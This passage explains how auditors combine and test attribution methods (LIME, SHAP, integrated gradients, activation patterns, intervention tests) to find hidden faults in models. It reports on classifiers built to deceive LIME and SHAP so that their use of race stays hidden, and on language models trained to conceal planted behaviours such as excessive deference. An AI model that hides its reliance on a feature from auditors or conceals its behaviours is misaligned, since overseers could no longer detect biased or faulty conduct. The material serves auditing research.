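In the tests so far, the faulty model was not built to hide its fault. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues) studied classifiers built to deceive LIME and SHAP. Both methods test a model on altered inputs, which often look unlike real data, so an attacker can train a detector to recognize them. The classifier then uses race to decide about real people but a harmless feature for inputs the detector flags, so the explanation shows the harmless feature.

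Chauhan and colleagues used the COMPAS data on criminal defendants and varied the detector's quality, measured by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. SHAP began to fail at an F1 of about 0.5 and did so gradually, whereas LIME began to fail at about 0.75 and did so abruptly. When they multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, the product stayed accurate up to an F1 of about 0.75, as LIME did, but then declined more slowly than LIME.

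Multiplication can also hide a bias that one of the methods reveals. In the following invented example, the attack has completely fooled SHAP but not LIME.

| Feature | LIME | SHAP | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Harmless feature | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.11 |

Multiplying the two scores ranks the harmless feature first, while averaging them still ranks race first. Chauhan and colleagues chose multiplication because they feared averaging would lose information when the two methods disagree, but multiplication loses more here. SHAP values can be negative, although Chauhan and colleagues describe them as lying between 0 and 1, and the product of two negative scores is positive.

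The main limitation, which Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge, is that the attacks targeted either LIME or SHAP and never the product. A method the attacker did not target is likely to keep some accuracy, which would explain some of the improvement. An attacker who knew about the product could train one detector on the altered inputs of both methods. The experiment also covers only one data set and doesn't compare the product with LIME and SHAP on ordinary models.

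### Extra tools for an agent that audits language models

Adding a method can also make an audit worse. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, across 56 language models and trained the models not to admit to them. An auditing agent, itself a language model, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent could chat with the model in every condition and had one extra tool in most, but the published comparison does not include larger sets of tools.

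With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which generates varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, raised the success rate to 58.0%. The worst tool, which shifts the model's internal activations in a direction meant to make it more honest, lowered the rate to 22.3%. The agent could still chat as before, so the additional evidence must have misled it or taken up effort better spent elsewhere.

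Summaries of conversations from another automated auditor, Petri, had a mixed effect. They helped the agent identify excessive deference in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but its successes on a behaviour related to animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Across both behaviours, the agent succeeded in 78 of 128 runs with the summaries and 77 without them. It would have succeeded in 101 if it had used the summaries only for excessive deference. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute such failures to agents that use a tool too little, can't separate signal from noise, or don't turn the evidence into a hypothesis.

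Most of these tools are for questioning a chatbot, so the percentages don't apply to heatmaps. But the calculation for caricatures and integrated gradients assumes that an auditor recognizes every warning from either method, and the agent failed to do this when given one extra tool.

The table compares the results of these tests. For the competition and for Denain and Steinhardt, the combined result is calculated from separately published results.

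| Study | What was combined | Fault | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues, benchmark | Pictures from nine synthesis methods | 12 trojans | Each method alone, with fewer pictures | Highest average, but not significantly |
| Casper and colleagues, competition | Five guesses, by majority vote | 4 secret trojans | Each entry alone | All 4 found; two entries also found all 4 |
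| Adebayo and colleagues | Nothing | Tag, stripes or blur | Faulty and normal networks | No reliable warning when the signal was unknown |
| Denain and Steinhardt | Caricatures and integrated gradients | 14 subtle faults | Best single method | 10 detected instead of 7; false alarms not measured |
| Chauhan and colleagues | LIME score times SHAP score | Concealed use of race | LIME and SHAP alone | More robust to attacks that did not target the product |
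| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat and one extra tool | 14 behaviours in 56 language models | Chat alone | Between 22.3% and 58.0%, compared with 35.5% |

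## When the methods agree and are wrong

Suppose that SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP all highlight the same corner of a hand radiograph. Most auditors would take this as good evidence that the network relies on something in that corner, and scientists often reason the same way. The philosopher William Wimsatt gave the classic defence of this reasoning in 1981, arguing that we should have more confidence in something we can detect in several independent ways, because separate methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. He also warned that methods may only appear independent, in which case their agreement is much weaker evidence.

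In 2018 another philosopher, Jonah Schupbach, proposed instead that a further method supports a conclusion if it rules out a rival explanation of the earlier results. Suppose the auditor worries that the corner is bright only because it contains sharp edges. Guided backpropagation can't settle this, because its maps trace edges anyway. KernelSHAP removes whole patches, so a high score for the corner makes the edge explanation less likely.

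Researchers who study explanation methods also rely on agreement. In *EXCODER*, a study of time-series classifiers, Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues (2026) take high agreement as a sign that the highlighted features influence the model and are not artefacts of one method. They add that disagreement isn't always bad, because methods may capture different aspects of a model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* recommends that practitioners use agreement as a sanity check, since the choice of method matters less if all of them give the same result.

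### What a second flag is worth

A hypothetical example can show how much agreement between methods adds. Of 1,000 trained models, 100 have a certain fault. One method flags 80% of the faulty models and 20% of the sound ones, or 80 faulty and 180 sound models. The chance that a flagged model is faulty is therefore 80/260, or 31%.

Now add a second method that is equally good and makes its errors independently. Both methods flag 64 of the faulty models and 36 of the sound ones, so a model with two flags is faulty with a probability of 64%. In general, if $F$ means that the model has the fault, $\bar F$ that it doesn't, and $A$ and $B$ that the two methods flag it, then

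$$\frac{P(F\mid A,B)}{P(\bar F\mid A,B)}=\frac{P(F)}{P(\bar F)}\times\frac{P(A\mid F)}{P(A\mid \bar F)}\times\frac{P(B\mid A,F)}{P(B\mid A,\bar F)}.$$

The odds start at 1 to 9, and each independent flag multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the second method always makes the same errors as the first, the second flag multiplies the odds by 1 instead of 4.

The table also includes a case in between, where the two methods' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

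| Errors of the two methods | Rule | Faulty models caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Chance that a flagged model is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Both flag | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| Independent | Either flags | 96 | 324 | 23% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | Both flag | 72 | 108 | 40% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | Either flags | 88 | 252 | 26% |
| Identical | Both or either | 80 | 180 | 31% |

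If the two methods' errors are independent, acting only when both flag a model reduces false alarms from 180 to 36 but raises missed faults from 20 to 36. Acting when either method flags it reduces missed faults to 4 but raises false alarms to 324.

A correlation of 0.5 between the two methods' errors removes most of the benefit of agreement. When both methods flag a fault, the chance that it is real is 40%, compared with 31% when one method flags it alone and 64% when two independent methods do. An auditor can't estimate this correlation from her maps, just as she can't estimate the one in the variance formula. She would need to run both methods on models known to be sound and count how often they raise the same false alarm.

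Agreement can even make a fault slightly less likely. Suppose the two methods always raise the same false alarms but miss faults independently. Both then flag 64 faulty and 180 sound models, so a second flag lowers the chance of a fault to 26%. A model that only one of them flags must be faulty. Real methods won't be this extreme, but their false alarms do coincide. In the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, all four gradient methods marked the hospital tag when explaining a network that ignored it.

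### An irrelevant feature that eleven methods credit

A *suppressor variable* is a feature that contains no information about the target but helps a model cancel noise in another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that most attribution methods credit such features, and they illustrate this with a small classification problem. The class $z$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the two features are

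$$x_1=z+\eta_1,\qquad x_2=\eta_2.$$

The noise terms $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ have variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ and a correlation of $c$. Only $x_1$ depends on the class. But since the two noise terms are correlated, $x_2$ helps to estimate the noise in $x_1$, and the best classifier subtracts this estimate. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive its weights:

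$$w_1=\alpha,\qquad w_2=-\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}.$$

With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio $c\,s_1/s_2$ is 1.01, and the weights are 0.70 for $x_1$ and −0.71 for $x_2$. The irrelevant feature, $x_2$, gets the slightly larger weight in magnitude. If the standard deviation of the noise in $x_1$ were three times that in $x_2$, the weight of $x_2$ would be 2.4 times that of $x_1$ in magnitude. Subtracting $x_2$ raises the classifier's accuracy from 87% with $x_1$ alone to 97%, although $x_2$ alone is no better than guessing.

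For the input $x_1=-0.3$, $x_2=-1.2$, $x_1$ alone would indicate class −1. But judging by $x_2$, the noise in $x_1$ is about −1.21, and subtracting that leaves 0.91, so the classifier predicts class 1. Its output is 0.70 × (−0.3) − 0.71 × (−1.2) = 0.64. With the average input (0, 0) as the baseline, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SHAP all assign −0.21 to $x_1$ and 0.85 to $x_2$. (Wilming and colleagues print a formula with squared terms for integrated gradients, but a linear model has a constant gradient, so the definition gives the weight times the input's difference from the baseline.) A reader would naturally conclude from this agreement that $x_2$ is evidence for class 1.

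Haufe and colleagues list eleven methods that assign importance to suppressors, including the gradient, LIME, LRP, integrated gradients, SHAP, counterfactual explanations and permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much worse the model does. They note that Shapley values can depend on how one defines the value of a set of features. In one version, based on the variance the features explain, $x_2$ gets zero.

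On a linear model, the gradient, LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP all reduce to the weights or to the weights times the input, so their agreement here shows little more than that $w_2$ isn't zero.

The usual removal test of faithfulness supports the same conclusion. Setting the weight of $x_2$ to zero raises the mean squared error from 0.23 to 0.48, so a method that assigns importance to $x_2$ passes the test.

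Real data contain suppressors too. Haufe and colleagues mention a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model that predicts the disease from blood pressure may use age to correct for the rise. In photographs, lighting or weather could play the same role. All three methods might highlight the corner of the hand radiograph for a similar, harmless reason. The network may use the blank background there to estimate the exposure of the film and correct the brightness of the bones.

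Suppressors also make it harder to detect unfair treatment. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease that is equally common in men and women and a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the normal level is 10 for women and 14 for men, and that the disease adds 3. A model that knows each patient's sex can subtract the right baseline and diagnose everyone correctly. The attribution methods would all assign sex high importance, so an auditor trying to remove bias might ask the developer to delete that column. Deleting it would instead introduce bias, because the model would have to use one threshold for everyone. A threshold of 13.5, for example, would miss every sick woman, whose level is 13, and flag every healthy man, whose level is 14.

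The same paper tested whether the problem extends beyond two features by training linear classifiers on small synthetic images that contained a pattern related to the class and a distracting pattern unrelated to it. Most of the methods tested, including LIME, SHAP, LRP and Anchors, could not distinguish the pixels related to the class from the suppressors.

### Whether the methods are wrong about suppressors

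Defenders of attribution methods can reasonably reply that the classifier does use $x_2$. Changing $x_2$ alone changes the output, and a faithful explanation should show this. One of the axioms behind integrated gradients requires a feature to get a non-zero score if an input and its baseline differ only in that feature and the model's outputs for them differ. The inputs (0, 1) and (0, 0) differ only in $x_2$, and their outputs are −0.71 and 0.

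Haufe and colleagues instead want methods to satisfy the *statistical association property*, which allows a feature a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. In their example, $x_2$ has no such association, so its score must be zero. No method can satisfy both this property and the axiom, so the dispute is about what a score should mean.

A developer who wants to delete unused columns needs to know which ones affect the output, and the attribution methods are suited to that. A regulator who asks whether a hiring model unduly relies on sex also needs to know how the model uses it. The model may exploit a link between sex and past hiring decisions, or it may use sex to remove an irrelevant difference from another feature. Both uses produce a non-zero weight, and the weights alone cannot distinguish them because the difference lies in the training data.

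Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues identify several methods that give the suppressor a score of exactly zero, all of which use the statistics of the data. The simplest is the *activation pattern*, the covariance between a feature and the model's output. In the example, it is zero for $x_2$ because the classifier subtracts the part of $x_1$ that $x_2$ can predict.

The activation pattern has the opposite weakness. A bone-age model might use only the growth plates and ignore the hospital tag. If the tag appears on films of pre-pubertal hands, and the model gives those films a high pre-puberty score, the tag and the score vary together. The activation pattern would then assign importance to the tag.

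| Kind of feature | Changing it alone changes the output | Associated with the class | Gradient, integrated gradients | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature the model uses | Yes | Yes | Credit | Credit |
| Spurious feature the model ignores | No | Yes | No credit | Credit |
| Suppressor | Yes | No | Credit | No credit |

An auditor who ran the gradient and integrated gradients could not tell the first kind of feature from the third. If she replaced one of them with the activation pattern, agreement between the two methods would mean that the model uses the feature and that the feature is related to the class. On Schupbach's account, the activation pattern is a good second method because it rules out a specific rival explanation.

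The evidence on suppressors comes mainly from linear models, and real suppressors are rarely completely unrelated to the target. Haufe and colleagues report that extensions of the activation pattern to non-linear models did well on synthetic benchmarks, but auditors can't yet assume that the table holds for deep networks.

### Why SHAP and integrated gradients can fail together

Auditors often pair SHAP with integrated gradients because SHAP needs only the model's outputs, while integrated gradients uses its gradients. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that the two methods share a limitation, which follows from two properties. Both satisfy completeness, meaning that the feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. Both are also *linear* in the paper's sense, meaning that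 if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function.

For a model that is such a sum, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, the two properties leave no freedom at all. The score of feature $j$ has to be

$$f_j(x_j)-\mathbb E\,f_j(X_j),$$

where $X_j$ is the feature's value in the baseline. SHAP and integrated gradients therefore agree exactly on every model of this kind if they use the same baseline. The auditor could have predicted the agreement without running either method.

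The shared score doesn't necessarily answer her question. Three models can serve as examples, each with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 2.

| Behaviour between 0 and 2 | SHAP | Integrated gradients | Gradient at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rises to 1 halfway, then stays flat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rises to 1.5 at an input of 1.5, then falls to 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

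If the input increases slightly, the first model's output rises, the second's stays the same and the third's falls. SHAP and integrated gradients give the same score to all three.

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues generalizes this. A user wants to distinguish between two ways in which a model might behave when one feature changes a little, such as rising and falling. She may use any rule that turns the scores into a decision, including one with a random element. The theorem holds under three conditions:

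- The feature can vary continuously around its current value.
- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user asks about.
- The possible models are varied enough to combine any behaviour near the input with suitable behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLU units meet this condition if they are reasonably large.

Under these conditions there is always a rising model and a falling model with identical scores. If the user's rule is to answer "falling" with probability $q$ given those scores, she is right about the falling model with probability $q$ and about the rising model with probability $1-q$. Her worst-case success rates on the two kinds of model therefore can't add up to more than 1, which is what she would achieve by guessing. Running both SHAP and integrated gradients on the models in the last table would not help her.

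People do draw the inferences that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers studying clinical trials who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. But a Shapley value can also be zero because a feature's effects cancel out. In a two-feature model, for example, this happens if a feature raises the output by 0.2 when it is revealed first and lowers it by 0.2 when it is revealed last.

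The theorem is a worst-case result, so it shows that misleading models exist but not that the auditor's network is one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues add that the methods can fail on average, both for randomly drawn polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard data sets of tables and images. The theorem also doesn't cover every question. A yes-or-no column such as sex doesn't meet the first condition because it doesn't vary continuously. The second condition fails if the auditor asks what would happen if the feature went all the way to a single baseline value. In the three models above, the score of 1 is exactly the effect of that change.

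The shared score may therefore be a fair guide to the effect of removing the hospital tag but a poor guide to the effect of making it slightly fainter. To measure the effect of fading, it would be better to combine SHAP with the plain gradient than with integrated gradients, because the plain gradient distinguishes the three models in the table.

### High agreement about a model that may ignore its input

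Hahn and colleagues published figures that allow a rough check of whether high agreement goes with accurate explanations. They measured the average cosine similarity between the scores that different methods gave to the same model. They also deleted the features that each method ranked highest and compared the damage with that from deleting features at random.

One of their data sets contains vibration measurements from machine tools, and 96% of its examples belong to one class. For a model called DLinear, the four explanation methods had an agreement of 0.84, but deleting the time points they ranked highest lowered the model's performance no more than deleting random ones. With random deletions, the model's F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was 0.49. A classifier that always chooses the common class gets the same score, because its F1 is about 0.98 for that class and zero for the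 other. DLinear probably gave the same answer whatever the researchers deleted. Its underlying scores may still have varied a little, so the explanations weren't necessarily meaningless, but the methods' agreement was not evidence that the highlighted points determined the model's answer.

Cosine similarity also makes agreement look higher than it is. Two unrelated lists of random scores between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. If most of the scores in the comparison were positive, 0.84 is not much above that.

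On heartbeat recordings, the researchers compared a network that received the raw signal with one that received a coarse symbolic version. The explanation methods agreed more on the symbolic network (0.87) than on the raw-signal network (0.71). But deleting the highest-ranked features lowered the symbolic network's F1 score by only 0.02 to 0.07 more than random deletion did, while the difference for the raw-signal network was 0.12 to 0.21. The comparison is rough because the two networks had different inputs. Still, an auditor who chose the network with higher agreement would have picked the one whose explanations did worse on the deletion test.

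### Training a model until its explanations agree

A developer can also raise agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* trains neural networks on tabular data to minimize

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,D,$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ measures the prediction errors, $D$ measures the disagreement between the gradient and integrated gradients, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. On housing data from California, the share of feature pairs that these two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also improved for methods that played no part in the training: SmoothGrad and LIME went from 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, to 79%. The cost in accuracy was small, less than two percentage points on a data set about electricity prices.

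To check whether the explanations had become meaningless, the researchers added columns of random numbers to the data and counted how often one of them appeared among the five highest-ranked features. For LIME on the electricity data, this happened 11.8% of the time with ordinary training and 9.1% with the new training. Random rankings would have produced a rate above 98%. For SmoothGrad on bank marketing data, the new training reduced the rate from 43.1% to less than 1%.

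This is reassuring about random columns but not about suppressors, because the methods would agree on a suppressor too and would mislead anyone who reads a high score as evidence of a link with the target. The classifier in the suppressor example is linear, and the gradient and integrated gradients agree most easily on linear models, after adjusting for their different units. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* acknowledges that more agreement alone doesn't make a model easier to interpret. A developer with something to hide could also deliberately build a model that misleads several explanation methods at once.

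### A score that predicts agreement with another model

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, uses agreement between models instead of methods. The study trained five classifiers on each of 24 tabular data sets: four based on decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest) and a logistic regression. For each case on which all five made the same prediction, it computed SHAP values for every model. The *reliability score* of a case is the average rank correlation between the explanations of $k$ models,

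$$R(x)=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\big(\varphi_i(x),\varphi_j(x)\big),$$

where $\varphi_i(x)$ is the list of SHAP values for model $i$ and $\rho$ is Spearman's coefficient.

To validate the score, the study computed it from four models and checked whether the fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs. It agreed 89.2% of the time when the score was above 0.7 and 34.1% of the time when the score was below 0.5, so the score predicts agreement quite well. But the test only measures stability across models. It can't show that any explanation is correct, because it never compares an explanation with what the model does. Thackshanaramana describes the score as a heuristic without formal guarantees.

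The choice of models also affects the score. Explanations of two tree-based models had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.42 for a tree-based model and the logistic regression. Four of the five models were tree-based, so a high score partly reflects how similar the models are. In an extreme case elsewhere in the paper, XGBoost models trained with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1. XGBoost makes no random choices by default, so the study was probably comparing identical models.

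A low score doesn't show that an explanation is wrong either. The researcher examined 200 people in census data for whom XGBoost and the logistic regression made the same income prediction. In 99.5% of these cases, at least one of the three highest-ranked features differed. The top three were typically marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and education, sex and age for the logistic regression. Each explanation may be right about its own model. An auditor of the logistic regression who dismissed every low-scoring explanation could miss the only sign that the model relies on sex.

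### How a consensus affected three experts

Agreement also changes how people look at the evidence, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) observed in *DECODE* with explanations of a language model's internal features. A second network had split the model's activations into 16,384 features, and three other language models had each described what activates each feature. The researchers built an interface that groups similar phrases from the three descriptions and shows where they agree. They treat this agreement as a stand-in for reliability because nobody knows the correct descriptions, but they warn that it may reflect biases the three language models share.

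Three interpretability experts used the interface to judge whether the descriptions fitted the texts that activated each feature. All three relied mainly on the consensus to understand what a feature meant. P1 and P3 formed their own idea from the texts before reading the consensus, while P2 read the consensus first.

For one feature, the consensus was "missing". P2 searched the texts for that idea, found few matches and decided the descriptions needed revision. On a closer look, P2 noticed that the texts expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the label to well explained. P2 reversed two other labels in the same way. Kim and colleagues call this anchoring, when an early piece of information has too much influence on a judgment. They did not see it in the other two experts.

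In the example the researchers describe, the consensus was right. P2 read an accurate description too literally and rejected it, so the case doesn't show that a false consensus deceived an expert. P2 also scored highest of the three experts when the researchers compared the experts' hand-assigned labels with a reference set (0.65, compared with 0.60 and 0.63), though that set reflected one researcher's judgment, made with the help of a language model. The anchoring effect is plausible, but the study had only three experts and no control group, so the effect still needs a proper test.

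P1's experience shows why it helps to check the consensus against the texts. P1 couldn't find a common theme in the texts for one feature and considered the consensus, "careful examination of records", as a possible answer. P1 then went back to the texts, found several that didn't fit, and marked the descriptions for revision.

Kim and colleagues recommend that such tools show the evidence first and then the consensus. The auditor of the bone-age network could follow the same order by writing down what she sees on a film, including anything odd in the corners, before she opens the three maps.

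## Confirming a suspected fault by changing the data or the model

Suppose the auditor's notes mention lettering in a corner of several films, and her explanation methods highlight the same corner. She has good reason to suspect that the bone-age network relies on the hospital tag, but she hasn't confirmed it. To check, she needs an *intervention test*, which means changing the films, the training data or the network and measuring how the output changes.

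People often try to infer the result of such a test from an attribution instead of running the test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives published examples, such as the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. No standard method supports such claims without strong extra assumptions. Bilodeau and colleagues show that their theorem about SHAP and integrated gradients also applies to the question of whether a model responds to a spurious feature at all. They suggest changing the feature many times and running the model on each version.

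### The spurious score

Adebayo and colleagues used a test of this kind to establish which of their networks relied on the tag. It starts with images that don't contain the signal and that the network doesn't already assign to the suspect class $j$. The *spurious score* is the share of these images that move to class $j$ when someone adds the signal:

$$\text{score}=P\big(\hat y(x^{+})=j \,\big|\, \hat y(x)\neq j\big).$$

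Here $\hat y$ is the class the network predicts, $x$ is the original image and $x^{+}$ is the same image with the signal added.

Suppose the auditor has 500 untagged films, and the network classifies 100 of them as pre-puberty. She pastes the tag onto the other 400, and 356 of them switch to pre-puberty. The score is 356/400 = 0.89, which is above the researchers' cut-off of 0.85 for a spurious network. A normal network had to score below 0.1.

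She has to leave the first 100 films out of the calculation because they are already in the suspect class. If she included them, a network that ignored the tag would score 100/500 = 0.20 and would not count as normal.

The cut-offs created two clearly different groups of networks for an experiment. A score of 0.4 belongs to neither group, but an auditor shouldn't dismiss it, because the tag would still override the bones on two films out of five. She should also report the uncertainty. With 400 films, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 0.89 is 0.86 to 0.92. With 40 films, it would be about 0.76 to 0.95, which includes the cut-off.

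A high score can mislead because pasting a tag also adds a bright rectangle with hard edges. The auditor should repeat the test with a blank rectangle of the same size and brightness. If the blank rectangle changes the prediction for 12 of 400 films, the lettering matters. If it changes the prediction for 340, the network reacts to any bright rectangle. That is still a fault, but it would affect other films too, such as those with metal markers.

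A low score can also mislead. The network may recognize the tag only at a certain size or in a certain corner, so the pasted tags should match real ones. Because the score counts only changes in the predicted class, a tag that raises the probability of pre-puberty from 0.05 to 0.45 on every film could still score zero if another class is always more probable. She should therefore record the change in probability too.

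### Removing the tag

Adding the tag tests whether it is sufficient for the prediction, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results, as four simple networks illustrate.

| How the network recognizes pre-puberty | Tag added to an older hand | Tag removed from a young hand |
|---|---|---|
| By the tag alone | Switches to pre-puberty | Leaves pre-puberty |
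| By the tag or young bones; either is enough | Switches to pre-puberty | No change |
| By the tag and young bones together | No change | Leaves pre-puberty |
| By young bones alone | No change | No change |

An auditor who only removed tags would miss that the second network misclassifies every tagged teenager, and one who only added tags would miss that the third fails on young children whose films have no tag.

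Removing a tag from a radiograph means putting something else in its place. If the result looks unlike any training image, the network is extrapolating, and its output may reveal little about how it handles real radiographs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work by Hooker and colleagues in which the damage done by unnatural inputs could entirely explain why an attribution appeared faithful. A dark patch does little harm in the dark margin of a radiograph but much more in the middle of a face. A simple control is to cover another part of the margin with a patch of the same size. If covering the tag changes 60% of the predictions and covering an empty area changes 55%, the patch itself probably causes most of the effect.

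Editing software can instead replace the tag with realistic background. The image looks more natural, but the auditor then depends on a second model, which someone also has to validate. For example, a program that removes a necktie from a portrait might also change the collar or the mouth. Subtracting the edited image from the original shows where they differ. Exporting the same film with and without the tag, if the hospital can do so, is better still because it requires no editing.

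With tabular data, the equivalent mistake is to create an impossible record, for example by switching a person's sex but leaving "husband" in another column. Ruggeri and colleagues changed both columns for this reason.

### Retraining without the tag

If the auditor has access to the training data, she can erase the tags from the training films, train a new network and compare it with the original. If the spurious score falls from 0.89 to 0.03, the tags caused the original network's reliance on them. She should train several networks on each version of the data, because random seeds alone can make two networks differ.

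This test examines the data and the training procedure. It can't show what the original network does, because the new network is a different model. The new network may also be unsound even if its spurious score is low. Without the tag, it may learn to recognize the hospital by the exposure of its films, just as a credit model trained without a column for sex can still infer sex from other columns.

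Removing a spurious cue and retraining can lower a model's accuracy on the original test set and raise it on data from elsewhere, as with the newsgroup classifier. Lower accuracy on test films that still have the tag is therefore not evidence that the tag was a legitimate cue.

### Ablating a channel

Suppose one channel of the network responds strongly to tagged films. The auditor can *ablate* the channel (hold its activation at a fixed value such as zero) and measure the spurious score again. If the score falls from 0.89 to 0.14, while ablating other channels of similar strength leaves it almost unchanged, much of the tag's effect passes through this channel. Unlike retraining, this test applies to the network under audit.

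If the score stays at 0.89, other channels may carry the same information. If both the score and the accuracy on untagged films fall, the channel may detect sharp edges in general, including those of the growth plates. Zero may also be an unusual value for the channel, in which case its average on untagged films is a better replacement.

Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes a case in which explanations led researchers to change their model. Their networks classified faces in the CelebA photographs as smiling or not smiling, and consistently misclassified people with neckties as not smiling. Saliency maps produced by Concept-wise Relevance Propagation highlighted the neckties. The method also identified the neurons most closely related to this unwanted concept.

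The researchers then tried several ways of making the networks ignore the concept without retraining them from scratch. Most of these removed the unwanted focus from the saliency maps and improved measures of fairness between groups. The improvement in fairness is stronger evidence than the change in the maps, because a network could keep using neckties after the maps stop showing them. But one method optimized the decision threshold, which can improve a fairness measure without changing what the network responds to. Adding neckties to photographs and removing them would directly test whether the networks rely on them.

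### Comparing error rates between groups

The fairness measures that Stefanowski mentions include *equalized odds* and *demographic parity*. For a smile classifier, equalized odds requires the same rates of correctly and falsely detected smiles in every group. Demographic parity requires the classifier to label the same share of each group as smiling. If the women in a collection smile more often than the men, a perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity.

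The following counts are invented.

| Group | Smiling people | Smiles missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with neckties | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| Men without neckties | 700 | 84 | 12% |
| All men | 1,000 | 174 | 17.4% |
| Women, none with neckties | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

Comparing error rates is enough to show that the classifier misses more men's smiles than women's, but it doesn't show why. Among people without neckties, the gap shrinks from 7.4 points to 2, so neckties are an obvious possible cause. But men in formal portraits may also smile with their mouths closed, which would make their smiles harder to detect with or without a necktie. Only editing the photographs can distinguish between these explanations. The error rates also depend on the labels, so if the people who labelled the photographs overlooked the same smiles as the classifier, the table would understate the problem.

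### Dependence and unfairness

An intervention test can prove that a model depends on a feature without showing that the dependence is unfair. The blood-marker model in the section on suppressor variables depends on the patient's sex, and needs it to diagnose both sexes correctly. The bone-age network's reliance on the hospital tag is a fault, but it may not disadvantage either sex if boys' and girls' films carry the tag equally often.

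A model can also treat a group worse without using the column that identifies it. A lending model that ignores sex may still reject creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men because it heavily weights uninterrupted employment. Switching the value in the sex column would then not change the model's decisions.

To establish unfairness, the auditor has to combine the intervention test with a comparison of errors between groups. She also has to ask whether the model's purpose justifies using the feature, which is a legal or ethical question that experiments on the model can't settle.

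### Testing the toolset on known models

The auditor also needs to test her explanation methods. She can train, say, 20 networks on films with a tag planted in one class and 20 on films without it, then use the spurious score to confirm which networks rely on the tag. She then gives the networks in random order to a colleague, who runs the usual methods and decides whether each one is faulty.

| | SmoothGrad | KernelSHAP | Either method |
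|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty networks missed (of 20) | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Clean networks flagged (of 20) | 4 | 3 | 5 |

In these invented results, KernelSHAP misses 7 of the 20 faulty networks (35%) but 5 of the 8 that SmoothGrad misses (63%), so their failures overlap considerably. The auditor could not have calculated this overlap from each method's individual miss rate. Compared with KernelSHAP alone, using both methods reduces the misses from 7 to 5 but raises the false alarms from 3 to 5. With only 40 networks, these figures are rough. The 95% interval for 5 false alarms out of 20 is about 11% to 47%.

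The planted fault has to resemble the suspected one, because a toolset that detects tags may be useless for detecting blurred backgrounds. Even with a similar fault, the measured miss rate is probably too low, since planted faults are often easier to find than natural ones. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, such tests are especially useful for text because many misleading cues in text are single words or fixed phrases, which are easy to insert and verify.

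### Why faithfulness metrics disagree

Nobody knows the true attributions for most models, so, as *XAI-Units* (2025) notes, faithfulness metrics usually give only a rough idea of how one explanation method compares with others. An auditor who can't train control networks therefore has only weak grounds for trusting the explanation that scores best.

The metrics also rank explanations differently. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares three of them on tabular data:

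- *Ablation* disturbs features in order of importance and measures how the model's performance falls.
- *Prediction gap* disturbs only the top $k$ features and measures how far the prediction moves.
- *Bottleneck distance* compares the overall shape of one set of explanations with that of the others and favours the set closest to the rest.

The researchers first took the correct explanations of a logistic regression and shuffled a growing share of them between data points, which gave a series with a known order of faithfulness. Only ablation ranked the series correctly. Bottleneck distance barely changed until half the explanations were matched to the wrong data points, and the prediction gap did not fall steadily.

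They then ranked Deep SHAP, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, each with four baselines, and random explanations. The three metrics showed little agreement. They also computed the prediction gap for integrated gradients with different settings on a network that detects spam. The best baseline was the opposite class for $k$ up to 11, the training data for $k$ from 12 to 41, and each feature's median for larger $k$. With one type of disturbance, random explanations scored higher than integrated gradients with the median baseline.

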